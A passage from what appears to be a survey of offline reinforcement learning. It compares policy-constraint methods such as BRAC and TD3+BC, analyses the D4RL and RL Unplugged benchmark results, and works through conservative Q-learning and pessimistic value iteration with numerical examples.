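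Some later methods define support more directly. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the density of logged actions with a variational autoencoder and penalizes actions with low density. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes only actions outside the estimated support. In *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mao, Zhang and colleagues proved that their support-constrained method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy within the support, assuming no approximation or sampling error.

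### Simple penalties did as well

BCQ and BEAR differed from standard actor-critic algorithms in several ways at once, which made it hard to tell which changes mattered. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework called BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic) so that they could change one component at a time. The actor maximizes

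expected Q(s, a) − α · D(π, β)

where D is any measure of the difference between the two policies. In one version, called policy regularization, the penalty appears only here. In the other, called value penalty, it also enters the critic's target, which becomes r + γ[Q(s', a') − αD]. The critic then marks down actions that lead to states where the policy departs from the log, so the policy has a reason to avoid those states in advance.

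They tested the variants on four simulated robots with five logs each, all built from a partly trained policy. In four of the five logs, 40% of transitions came from the policy itself, 40% from a noisy version and 20% from random actions. For each variant and robot, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, and chose the combination with the best average performance in the simulator.

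Most of the complications were unnecessary. A fixed penalty weight did slightly better than BEAR's adaptive one, two Q-networks did nearly as well as four, and taking the lower of two estimates did about as well as the weighted blend. Value penalty did slightly better than policy regularization. MMD, two ways of estimating KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) all performed similarly. BCQ always improved on the partly trained policy but did clearly worse than a KL value penalty.

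Wu and colleagues also found that BEAR wasn't working as described. At its recommended threshold, the penalty weight rose throughout training, which implied that the policy almost never satisfied the MMD constraint. In effect, BEAR heavily penalized the policy for differing from the logged actions, so its good results are weak evidence for the support theory.

They briefly tried measures designed for support and saw no clear benefit. They suspected that noise in these logs changed which states the robot reached more than it varied the actions within a state. The composition of the logs probably mattered too. In the logs with occasional random actions, between 68% and 76% of actions came from the partly trained policy, so staying close to the most common behaviour did little harm. In the left/right example, the good action makes up only 20% of actions. The experiments therefore show that support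 constraints weren't needed on these logs, but don't test the case for which Kumar and colleagues proposed them.

Tuning mattered more than the choice of penalty. When Wu and colleagues applied the best settings for MMD to KL, KL wrongly appeared worse. The learned Q-values were also a poor guide to which settings would perform well, so someone with only logged data had no obvious way to choose them.

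### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took the simplification further. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, leaves TD3's critic unchanged and adds a behaviour cloning term to the actor's objective. The actor maximizes the average over logged pairs (s, a) of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action. The method uses no generative model, and its only other change is to rescale each state feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the log.

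The weight λ has to account for the scale of the rewards. If actions run from −1 to 1, the squared distance is at most 4 in each dimension, but Q-values might average 5 in one task and 5,000 in another. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = 2.5 / average |Q|

which they compute on each training batch. Multiplying all rewards by ten now leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged.

This scaling does not account for how much the choice of action matters. With left and right again encoded as −0.5 and +0.5, the squared distance averaged over the 80/20 log is 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right, so the penalty is 0.6 larger for right. The average Q-value is 3.6, which makes λ about 0.69 and scales right's advantage of 8 to about 5.6. This outweighs the extra penalty, so the policy goes right. If the same choice occurs in a long task where Q-values average 100, λ falls to 0.025 and the same advantage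 scales to only 0.2. The policy then favors left, even though the critic is correct.

TD3+BC averaged 65.3 on 15 robot-movement logs from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Fisher-BRC, a much more complicated method, averaged 65.0, and cloning averaged 39.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unlogged actions, averaged 51.0 when Fujimoto and Gu ran its published code, though they noted that this code scored below CQL's reported results.

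On logs from a mediocre policy, TD3+BC scored 74.0 on average and behavior cloning scored 26.0. The gap was almost as large on logs that were half expert and half mediocre (103.7 and 56.4), but much smaller on logs that recorded only a mediocre policy's earlier training (33.3 and 20.9). TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, compared with 2 hours 12 minutes for Fisher-BRC and 4 hours 11 minutes for CQL.

Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 gave almost the same results, but performance fell on some tasks at 1, which gives more weight to copying, and at 4, which gives more weight to the critic. The trained policies were also unreliable, which was more worrying. A policy with a good average could do very badly on some of its ten test attempts, and results varied considerably between evaluations near the end of training. All the offline methods in the comparison had this problem, but TD3 trained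 online did not. Unreliability matters more offline because the user may have to deploy the final policy without testing it first.

### One strength for every state

TD3+BC and most BRAC variants use one penalty strength for the whole log, but a mixed-quality log may need different strengths in different states. The example can be extended with a second state, in which the logged action is always to go straight and earns 10. The fitted model gives swerving a probability of 0.1%, and the critic values it at 30 when it is worth 0. The KL penalty with α = 1, which earned 9.6 in the first state, makes the policy swerve almost every time in the second. With α = 8, the policy swerves only about 1% of the time there, but it earns 5.2 in the first state. With α = 4, it earns about 7.1 in the first state and 8.7 in the second. A policy with a correct support constraint would earn 10 in both.

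In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in a maze. The logged actions consistently led towards the goal in the narrow corridors but went in many directions in the wide rooms. The researchers tested CQL and a method that copies logged actions with weights based on their estimated value. Both methods copied the aimless behaviour in the rooms and got stuck when the constraints were strong, and hit the corridor walls when the constraints were weaker. A version of CQL that approximates a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time.

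Singh and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a single penalty strength can safely improve the policy, even if the best strength is chosen with full knowledge of the results. The limit tightens as the distance the policy must move from the logged actions varies more between states, and rarely visited states count for more. They found little such variation in the standard D4RL logs, which may explain why simple penalties did so well there.

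Adjusting the constraint's strength automatically is only a partial solution. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes TD3+BC's balance during training so that one configuration can work on logs of different quality. In *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a network to set a separate strength for each state, increasing it where the policy gives logged actions too little probability. On poor logs, this pulled the policy towards bad actions, so they applied the constraint only to trajectories with high returns. In broad logs, those trajectories miss many states, so they used a separately trained value function to select the better actions, which again required reliable value estimates.

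## 2020: the D4RL benchmark and its first results

Most of the logs in the robot experiments of 2018 and 2019 came from partly trained policies, sometimes with added noise. A method can succeed on such a log by staying near one mediocre policy and improving it a little. It rarely has to choose between competent and poor behaviour.

The returns that Wu and colleagues published show that these logs revealed little about how the methods differed. In one of their HalfCheetah logs, the partly trained policy earned 4,206 when it acted without noise. The eight penalized variants of BRAC all earned between 5,923 and 6,307. Plain SAC, which has no protection against extrapolation error, earned 6,174, more than BCQ (5,693) or BEAR (5,435). On the matching Walker2d log, SAC earned only about 214, but the eight variants again earned fairly similar returns, between 2,863 and 3,490. Cloning did clearly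 worse than the penalized methods on both logs, so the tests could show that using rewards helped, but not whether an elaborate method was better than a simple one.

Fu and colleagues built D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) to provide harder and more varied tests. It has 42 datasets in seven groups of tasks, and the data sources include trained policies, hand-written controllers and human demonstrators.

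### What the logs contain

Each D4RL task pairs a fixed log for training a policy with a simulator for testing it. Real logs would be more convincing, but scoring a new policy on them requires either running it in the real system or estimating its return from the log (off-policy evaluation). Fu and colleagues judged such estimates too unreliable for a benchmark. They cite a 2017 ad-placement contest in which the estimates varied so much, despite an enormous log, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

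The locomotion tasks use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four kinds of log for each robot.

| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random | A policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | A SAC policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | The replay buffer from training up to the medium level | About 101,000 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, 201,000 for Hopper |
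| medium-expert | Equal amounts of medium and expert data | 2 million |

Earlier studies had used logs much like the first three. Fu and colleagues added medium-expert to test mixtures of policies. They expected that methods that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour might fail when some of that behaviour is poor. Medium-expert is the simplest version of the mixed-quality problem, because half of the log comes from a policy that does the task well and the rewards indicate which half. Medium-replay is also a mixture, drawn from many successive policies, but it is 5 to 10 times smaller than the medium log, so a low score on it could come from the mixture or from the lack of data.

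The maze tasks test stitching. In Maze2D, a planner picks a random goal for a ball and plots waypoints to it, and a simple controller steers the ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball arrives, the planner picks another goal. The log covers the maze, but most of it is unrelated to the test goal, so a good policy has to assemble its route from parts of other recorded paths.

The controller that produced these logs stores the waypoint it is heading for, but the recorded state leaves it out. At a junction, the logs therefore contain both left and right turns from the same recorded state, and a cloned policy can only reproduce that mixture.

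AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot with eight joints, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The mazes come in three sizes: umaze (the smallest), medium and large. In the basic umaze log, the robot always walks from a fixed start towards a specific goal. The "diverse" logs use random starts and goals, while the "play" logs use hand-picked ones, which need not include the test goal.

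Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Its "human" logs contain only 25 demonstrations per task, which amount to between 5,000 and 11,310 transitions. For the "cloned" logs, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and combined the resulting data with an equal amount from the demonstrations. The cloned hammer log has a million transitions and the human one has 11,310, so an equal mixture seems to require repeating the same demonstrations many times. The cloned logs are therefore much larger but probably contain little skill that the demonstrations lack. The "expert" logs come from a policy that started from the demonstrations and improved through online reinforcement learning.

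The kitchen tasks use a robot arm that has to put several objects into a desired arrangement, for example with the microwave and a cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the light on. All three logs come from human demonstrations:

- "Complete" contains demonstrations that do everything in order. It is tiny, at 3,680 transitions.
- "Partial" has 136,950 transitions of less directed activity, but some of its trajectories solve the whole task. Copying could work if the learner picked the right ones.
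- "Mixed" is the same size and contains no complete solution, so the learner has to combine parts of different demonstrations.

The other two groups concern traffic. In Flow, automated vehicles smooth traffic on a ring road or at a merge, and the logs come from either random accelerations or a standard mathematical model of human driving. CARLA is a driving simulator in which the policy sees only small camera images.

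### Scores and tuning

Returns on these tasks have very different scales, so D4RL converts them to a normalized score:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

The random return is the average return of a policy that takes uniformly random actions. On HalfCheetah, the expert earns 12,135, and the published scores imply a random return of about −280. A policy cloned from the medium log earned 4,196, so its normalized score is 100 × (4,196 + 280) / (12,135 + 280) ≈ 36.1.

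The reference for the expert return differs between groups of tasks. For locomotion, it is a SAC agent trained online. For Maze2D and Flow, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and for AntMaze, the kitchen tasks and CARLA, it is an estimate of the highest possible return. An AntMaze score of 60 therefore means that the robot reached the goal in 60% of its attempts. A Flow score is a much weaker measure of absolute quality, since one offline method scored 196.4 on the merge task. Averages over all of D4RL are hard to interpret because they mix these scales.

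Fu and colleagues also tried to address hyperparameter tuning. Earlier researchers had usually chosen hyperparameters by running policies in the simulator, which someone with only a log cannot do. D4RL therefore designates some tasks for tuning and others for reporting results with the settings already fixed. Researchers could tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, then report on Hopper and Ant (a four-legged robot). In Adroit, they could tune on the pen and door tasks, then report on the hammer and ball tasks.

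This split is only a recommendation, and the original results don't really follow it. The published scores include none of the Ant locomotion tasks or the separate evaluation mazes. Instead, Fu and colleagues ran each method with its default settings wherever possible. That avoids tuning on the test tasks, but the scores then depend on how well each method's defaults suit an unfamiliar problem.

### The medium-expert result

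The first evaluation covered nine offline methods, including cloning and plain SAC trained on the fixed log. BEAR scored higher than cloning on 11 of the 12 locomotion datasets, and its designers had developed it on this kind of task. On the other 30 datasets, BEAR scored higher on 9 and cloning on 17, with 4 ties. Many of those differences are tiny, but BEAR's advantage over cloning did not extend beyond locomotion.

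These are some of the normalized scores that Fu and colleagues reported:

| Dataset | Cloning | Offline SAC | BEAR | BCQ | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 41.7 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 53.4 | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 96.3 | 110.9 | 98.7 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 6.4 | −0.1 | 40.1 | 57.5 | 111.0 |
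| maze2d-umaze | 3.8 | 88.2 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| antmaze-umaze | 65.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 74.0 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| kitchen-mixed | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 51.0 |

The two HalfCheetah rows are the most important for mixed-quality logs. Adding a million expert transitions to a million mediocre ones barely changed cloning's score, which was 36.1 without them and 35.8 with them. BEAR, BCQ and conservative Q-learning (CQL) all scored higher with the expert data, but none came near 100. If the mediocre half of the log scores about 36 and the expert half about 100, the average attempt scores about 68, which none of the nine methods reached.

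It is a little surprising that cloning gained nothing, since a clone that picked one of the two policies at the start of each attempt and stuck with it would score about 68. An ordinary clone picks again at every step, so it can switch between two different ways of running or average them into one that neither policy used. It probably also drifts into states that only the mediocre half of the log covers.

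The expert half seems usable once it is separated from the rest. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reran such tests in 2023 on a later version of the data. In those tests, cloning scored 45.8 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, but 86.4 when it copied only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns.

Hopper gave the opposite result. Cloning scored 29.0 on hopper-medium and 111.9 on hopper-medium-expert, the best of any offline method. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference is the average return of one particular agent. BCQ's score rose from 54.5 to 110.9. Cloning ignores rewards, so it cannot have succeeded by using them to identify the better half of the log. The maintainers later released new locomotion data that corrected Hopper's performance, and cloning scored 55.4 on that version in the 2023 rerun, so the original figure probably reflects a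 peculiarity of the first Hopper log.

The scores show that no method handled the medium-expert mixture reliably on all three robots. Fu and colleagues went further, concluding that mixtures were hard for every method and that, except on Hopper, the methods did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data. That fairly describes cloning and BRAC, but it understates the gains that BCQ and CQL made on HalfCheetah and leaves out CQL's 111.0 on walker2d-medium-expert, where cloning scored 6.4.

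The results on the random logs fit the earlier finding that unprotected methods do better with broad coverage. Offline SAC scored 30.5 on halfcheetah-random, close to the 35.4 of CQL, the best method there. It scored only −4.3 on the medium log and 1.8 on medium-expert, even though both contain much better running. But on the other two robots, no offline method scored above 12.2 from random data. A Hopper that acts randomly soon falls over, so its log probably contains little hopping to learn from.

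### Mazes, kitchens and hands

In the smallest AntMaze, cloning reached the goal 65% of the time and BCQ 79%. These scores are weak evidence of stitching, because the robot in that log was already walking from a fixed start to a specific goal. The antmaze-medium-play log was not collected with that fixed start and goal. On it, CQL scored 61.2 and every other method scored 0, including SAC trained online, which never found the reward by exploring. In the large maze, CQL fell to 15.8 on the play log, and BCQ, the only other method above 0, scored 6.7.

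CQL's result is the best evidence in the original evaluation that value learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from logs of undirected movement. It does not quite prove that CQL stitched together parts of different journeys, because some logged journeys may have passed through both the test's starting area and its goal. In that case, the policy needed only to recognise which journeys to follow. The evaluation did not distinguish between these two explanations.

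In the smallest Maze2D maze, plain offline SAC scored 88.2, far above all the methods designed for offline learning and even above SAC trained online, which scored 62.7. A million transitions of a ball crossing a small maze cover most positions and directions, so there is probably little extrapolation error. Methods that stay close to the logged actions may then copy the ball's wandering without any benefit. In the large maze, offline SAC dropped to −1.9, and the best method, the value-penalty version of BRAC, scored 40.6.

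No offline method scored above 40.6 on the medium or large Maze2D task, which also weakens Fu and colleagues' argument that the harder AntMaze tasks were feasible. They pointed out that the AntMaze logs cover each corridor several times, and that the same planner had produced the logs for Maze2D, which they said most methods could solve. CQL's success in the medium AntMaze is better evidence that a solution can be learned from the log.

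The kitchen-mixed log was meant to require the most stitching, but its scores include partial credit. Each of the four subtasks is worth 25 points, so a policy that completes two scores 50 without solving the full task. Cloning scored 47.5, an average of 1.9 subtasks, and CQL scored 51.0, or about 2.0. Neither result shows that the robot learned to assemble the whole sequence. Cloning did worse on the "complete" log (33.8), even though every demonstration in it solves the task. That log has 1/37 as many transitions, which probably left the clone unable to recover from small errors.

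On Adroit, the cloned logs helped far less than their size would suggest. On the pen task, behavioural cloning improved from 34.4 with the human log to 56.9 with the larger cloned log, but BCQ fell from 68.9 to 44.0. On the other three tasks, no method scored above 10 from either human or cloned data. With the expert log for the hammer task, behavioural cloning scored 125.6 and BEAR 127.3, so methods can learn to control the hand from a log that contains enough good behaviour.

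Many offline methods beat online SAC on Adroit and AntMaze, which Fu and colleagues counted as a success. Online SAC scored about 0 on nearly all of these tasks, so beating it did not require a high score, but the comparison does show that logged data is valuable when rewards are rare. The offline methods did worse on driving. Cloning had the highest score on CARLA's lane-following task, 31.8, and no method scored above 1.9 on its town task.

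### How far to trust the first results

The scores are averages over three random seeds, and the published tables give no measure of spread. Three runs are enough to take a gap between 0 and 61.2 seriously, but not to rank CQL's 51.0 above cloning's 47.5 on kitchen-mixed, particularly since an offline policy's score can vary a lot between evaluations. The tables also contain mistakes, since CQL's normalized scores do not match its raw returns on hopper-medium, walker2d-medium or hopper-medium-replay. The normalized scores for the first two appear to have been swapped.

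Default settings cast more doubt on the claim that some tasks were hard for every method. The two versions of BRAC scored between 76 and 82 on Walker2d's medium and medium-expert logs, but 1.9 and 0.8 on hopper-medium-expert. When Wu and colleagues tuned BRAC separately for each robot, its value-penalty version with KL divergence substantially outperformed the partly trained Hopper policy on all five logs. Their logs differed from D4RL's, so this doesn't prove that tuning would have raised BRAC's scores on the benchmark. But cloning could handle hopper-medium-expert, so BRAC's near-random scores there look more like the result of an unsuitable penalty or learning rate than a limit of the method.

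The defaults may also have favoured some methods over others. Three of CQL's four authors worked on D4RL, whereas the benchmark's creators had to rely on other people's code for methods such as BCQ. The results are a useful record of what a practitioner would have got from the available code in 2020, but weaker evidence of what each approach could achieve. Later re-evaluations changed several of the rankings.

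The simulators leave out much of what makes real logs difficult. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that D4RL does not examine randomness in the environment in any depth, although it matters in medicine, finance and advertising. The simulated robots are largely deterministic, so a trajectory with a high return usually contains good decisions. Success on medium-expert data therefore does not show that a method can distinguish good decisions from lucky outcomes. D4RL also has no tasks with very large sets of possible actions, such as recommending one item from a huge catalogue.

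### RL Unplugged

In the same year, DeepMind and Google Brain released another benchmark, *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues). It contains logs from 46 Atari games and several sets of simulated control tasks. Some of these tasks require using the body's own camera view to control a humanoid with 56 action dimensions or a virtual rodent. Others add difficulties found in real systems, such as delayed actions and random transitions.

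Most of the control logs come from complete training runs, so they mix early failures with later successes. Gulcehre and colleagues removed two-thirds of the successful episodes to limit the amount of good behaviour in the logs. They are therefore mixed-quality by design, though in a different way from D4RL's half-and-half mixtures. The results were similarly uneven. On the simple task of swinging up a pole, BRAC scored 869 and cloning 386. On the humanoid running task, cloning scored 382, BCQ 23 and BRAC 10.

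RL Unplugged went further than D4RL on tuning. It distinguished online policy selection, where researchers try every setting in the simulator and report the best, from offline policy selection, where they must choose using only the log. Online selection isolates the quality of the training method, but it overstates practical performance and favours methods with more settings to try. The benchmark assigns each task to one of the two procedures. Of the Atari games, 9 allow online selection and 37 require offline selection. Gulcehre and colleagues did not prescribe a method for offline selection because they did not think the existing ones were mature enough.

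They also reported trouble implementing SAC and scaling up BRAC and BCQ. They added that this showed only that implementation details matter, not that the algorithms fail. The low scores in D4RL may also reflect implementation details rather than failures of the algorithms.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that D4RL and RL Unplugged together covered most of the properties an offline RL benchmark should have. Its main criticism of RL Unplugged was that all its behaviour policies came from agents trained online, a limitation that D4RL's logs from humans and hand-coded policies were meant to address. The survey also found too few tasks outside Atari with random outcomes, and too few in which the environment changes over time.

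Both benchmarks are small compared with the logs that motivate the field. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) criticised them as relatively small and synthetic, and offered a log of over a million games of StarCraft II, a complex strategy game, played mostly by human amateurs. Agents trained on this log with offline reinforcement learning won more than 90% of their games against an earlier agent trained by behaviour cloning, but were still weaker than agents that could learn by playing.

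## 2020–2022: conservative value learning

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC limit which actions the policy can choose, but they do little to correct the critic. If the critic overvalues an unlogged action, the constraint has to keep the policy away from that action throughout training. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which instead trains the critic to give such actions low values. In the original D4RL evaluation, CQL was the only method to make much progress in the larger mazes.

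### The CQL loss

CQL keeps the usual Bellman error and adds a penalty. The critic minimizes

α · average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a') − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · average of [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

where both averages run over logged pairs (s, a), the sum covers every possible action a', and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The log-sum-exp term, log Σ exp Q(s, a'), is a smooth version of the maximum. In the three-action example, with estimates of 2 for left, 10 for right and the mistaken 12 for up, it equals 12.13. Minimizing it lowers each action's value in proportion to the action's softmax share, exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a'). Up receives 88% of the decrease, right 12% and left almost none, so the term mainly lowers the value of the action with the highest estimate.

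The −Q(s, a) term raises the values of logged actions in proportion to how often they occur. The Bellman error pulls those values back towards their targets. Unlogged actions have no target, so only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values counteracts the downward push on them.

CQL's penalty, the log-sum-exp of the Q-values minus the logged action's Q-value, equals the negative log of the probability that a softmax over the Q-values gives that action. This is the standard loss for behavior cloning with a softmax policy. CQL therefore trains one network both to predict returns and to predict the logged action, and α sets the balance between the two.

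Unlike BCQ and BEAR, CQL needs no separate model of the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues added it to SAC for robot control and to QR-DQN for Atari in about 20 lines of code. With continuous actions, the sum over actions in CQL's penalty becomes an integral, which they estimated by sampling.

### How the penalty can hide a good action

With a separate table entry for each action, the effect of the loss can be worked out exactly. Setting its derivative to zero for a logged action gives

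Q(s, a) = target − α · (softmax share / logged share − 1)

An action's value falls if its softmax share is larger than its share of the log, and rises if its softmax share is smaller. Up never appears in the log, so its value falls without limit for any α above zero. The targets for left and right are their true returns, 2 and 10, because the attempt ends after the choice.

| α | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Highest-valued action | Its true return | True return of the softmax policy |
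| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | up (estimated at 12) | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 6.19 | right | 10 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 3.66 | right | 10 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.63 | 3.47 | left | 2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.73 | 3.06 | left | 2 | 4.7 |

At α = 1, CQL removes the false estimate for *up*, as intended, and still ranks *right* well above *left*. But the penalty has already cut the gap between *right* and *left* from 8 to about 3.2, because *right* is rare in the log and has a large softmax share.

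The two actions' estimates are equal at α = 64/15, or about 4.27, where each action has a softmax share of one half. Left's estimate is 2 − 4.27 × (0.5/0.8 − 1) = 3.6, and right's is 10 − 4.27 × (0.5/0.2 − 1) = 3.6. This is also the log's average return, because the penalty moves value between logged actions without changing their frequency-weighted average. At higher α, left has the higher estimate, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate does worse than the clone's 3.6. As α grows further, the softmax shares approach the log's 80/20 split.

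The safe range for α shrinks quickly as the good action becomes rarer. If 10% of the logged actions went right and 90% went left, the two actions would tie at α = 1.8. If only 1% went right, they would tie at about 0.16. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies this threshold by ten, but a larger log with the same proportions does not change it.

### The lower-bound theorems

Kumar and colleagues proved two main results about the values CQL learns for a fixed policy π. For both, they assume that values are stored in a table rather than approximated by a network, that rewards are bounded, and that sampling errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. To simplify the proofs, they also assume that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability in each logged state.

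Their simpler loss has only a downward term. It lowers the average Q-value under some action distribution μ, which has to stay within the log's support. With high probability, the learned estimate Q̂ then satisfies

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) − α · (sum of μ/β) + (sum of sampling errors)

where β is the behaviour policy and both sums are expected discounted totals over the steps that follow when π acts. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling errors, the estimate is at or below the true value for every action in every logged state.

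Adding the upward term for logged actions gives a tighter bound but a weaker kind of guarantee. When μ equals π, the estimated value of the policy as a whole satisfies

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · (sum of D) + (sum of sampling errors)

where D = Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1). D is zero when the policy matches the log and positive otherwise. With a sufficiently large α, V̂ is a lower bound on the policy's value, but the estimates for individual actions can be too high. For a policy that always goes right in the example, D = 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, so CQL estimates its value as 10 − 4α, safely below 10. The estimate for left, which this policy never takes, becomes 2 + α, which is above its true value.

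The practical loss uses the softmax of the current Q-values in place of π. A further theorem extends the lower bound to this case if the policy stays close enough to that softmax, which is why the actor's learning rate was much lower than the critic's. In the example at α = 10, the softmax policy has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of 4.7, so the bound holds. It fails for the policy that always takes the highest-valued action, because that policy goes left, where the estimate is 3.73 and the true return is 2.

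A valid lower bound is also weak evidence that the policy is good, because a method could satisfy it by assigning very low values to everything. Kumar and colleagues addressed this with a safe-improvement theorem, which limits how far the final policy can fall below the behaviour policy. They also showed that CQL with μ = π is equivalent to maximizing the return in a model built from the log's transitions, minus a penalty proportional to D. In that sense CQL is closer to BRAC's value penalty than its loss suggests, although CQL's penalty enters through the critic.

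### What the CQL experiments showed

The clearest results came from logs that mix random and expert behaviour. CQL scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, whereas cloning scored 1.3, 0.7 and 10.1. The highest score by any other method on these logs was 53.0, by plain SAC on HalfCheetah. On medium-replay data, CQL's lead over cloning was smaller on HalfCheetah (46.2 against 38.4) but still large on Hopper (48.6 against 11.8). These averages over four seeds are good evidence that a conservative critic can find competent behaviour in a mixed log.

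The Atari experiments used small fractions of the DQN replay logs, a setting in which Agarwal and colleagues had seen performance fall. With 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for QR-DQN and 343 for the random ensemble mixture. On Breakout it scored 61.1, compared with 11.0 for the better of the other two. CQL's advantage mostly narrowed with 10% of the data, and it scored slightly lower on two of the five games, Seaquest and Asterix. One would expect this if conservatism mainly compensates for poor coverage.

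Kumar and colleagues also checked the lower bound by comparing predicted values with the returns the policies earned. On three Hopper logs, CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43. Without the upward term in the loss, they were too low by 23 to 157, as the theory predicts. BEAR's predictions were too high on all three logs, by as much as 1,399. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 Q-networks gave an error of 885,000 on hopper-medium.

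Some results depended heavily on implementation choices. One variant of CQL replaces the uniform distribution implicit in log-sum-exp with the previous policy. It scored 55.8 on human demonstrations of the pen task, compared with 37.5 for standard CQL, but only 4.6 on the medium AntMaze play dataset, compared with 61.2. The CQL paper reported that only CQL improved on cloning in the robot-hand tasks, but its comparison left out BCQ, which had outperformed cloning on the human pen data in the D4RL evaluation.

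### CQL on lopsided mixtures

From the worked example, we would expect poor results when good behaviour is rare. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL on such logs. For both Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they built five logs of a million transitions each, mixing random data with expert data and raising the random share from 50% to 90%. They trained CQL for a million updates with four seeds per log. Performance fell on both robots as the random share increased.

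The experiment alone does not show that excessive conservatism caused the decline. The dataset's total size stayed fixed, so expert transitions fell from 500,000 to 100,000, and this loss could explain some of the decline. Running CQL on only the 100,000 expert transitions would have helped separate these explanations.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues grouped the transitions into clusters and gave smaller clusters more weight during both sampling and training. They also multiplied the term that raises the values of logged actions by 1 + δ, which makes the value estimates less conservative. On the same HalfCheetah and Walker2d logs, performance declined much more slowly than with CQL, so there was enough expert data to do better than CQL had. On Hopper, the new method was only slightly better than CQL when 90% of the data were random and about equal to it otherwise.

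It is less clear that common bad actions outweighed rare good ones within the same state, as they do in the worked example. On a HalfCheetah log with 90% random data, the clustering put about 95% of the expert transitions in one group and none of the random transitions with them. The clustering used actions and rewards as well as states, but such a clean separation suggests that a random policy and an expert rarely reach the same states. CQL may have had trouble partly because most training updates were on states that a good policy never visits.

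Reducing conservatism is also risky. When Zhang and colleagues set δ too high, the Q-values tended to grow towards infinity and the policy's return fell to about zero. Singh and colleagues' maze experiments, described earlier, also suggest that the right amount of conservatism is hard to set, since no single strength of CQL's penalty suited both the corridors and the rooms.

### Why pessimism should help in theory

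The cautious value-based method described earlier can learn from a mostly poor log if it has enough examples of the good actions, so CQL's difficulty with rare good actions is not inherent in pessimism. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a similar guarantee for pessimistic methods with a valid measure of their own uncertainty.

The basic problem appears even in a single decision. Suppose a log contains 10,000 trials of one good action, whose true average reward is 1, and one trial each of 100 bad actions, whose true average reward is 0. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the highest reward logged for a bad action will typically be about 2.5. A learner that picks the action with the highest logged average will therefore usually choose a bad one, because its estimate, based on one trial, is unreliable. Jin and colleagues call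 this spurious correlation, because the same noise affects both the estimates and the choice between them.

Subtracting a margin of 4/√N from each average, where N is the number of times the action occurs, lowers the good action's estimate from 1 to 0.96 and the luckiest bad action's from 2.5 to −1.5. The learner then chooses the good action, even though the log contains almost no information about any particular bad action.

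Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, extends this idea to tasks with H steps. It works backwards from the last step, estimates each Bellman target from the log, subtracts an uncertainty margin Γ(s, a), and chooses the action with the highest result. The margin must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, with high probability. The shortfall from the optimal policy is then at most

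2 · Σ E[ Γ(s, a) ]

where the sum is over the H steps and the expectation is over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would encounter.

Because the margins are at least as large as the errors, the chosen policy earns at least its estimated value. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimate, so this value is at least as high as the optimal policy's estimate. The optimal policy's estimate is too low by at most twice the margin at each step, once for the error and once for the subtracted margin. In the single-decision example, the chosen policy therefore earns at most 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 less than the optimal policy.

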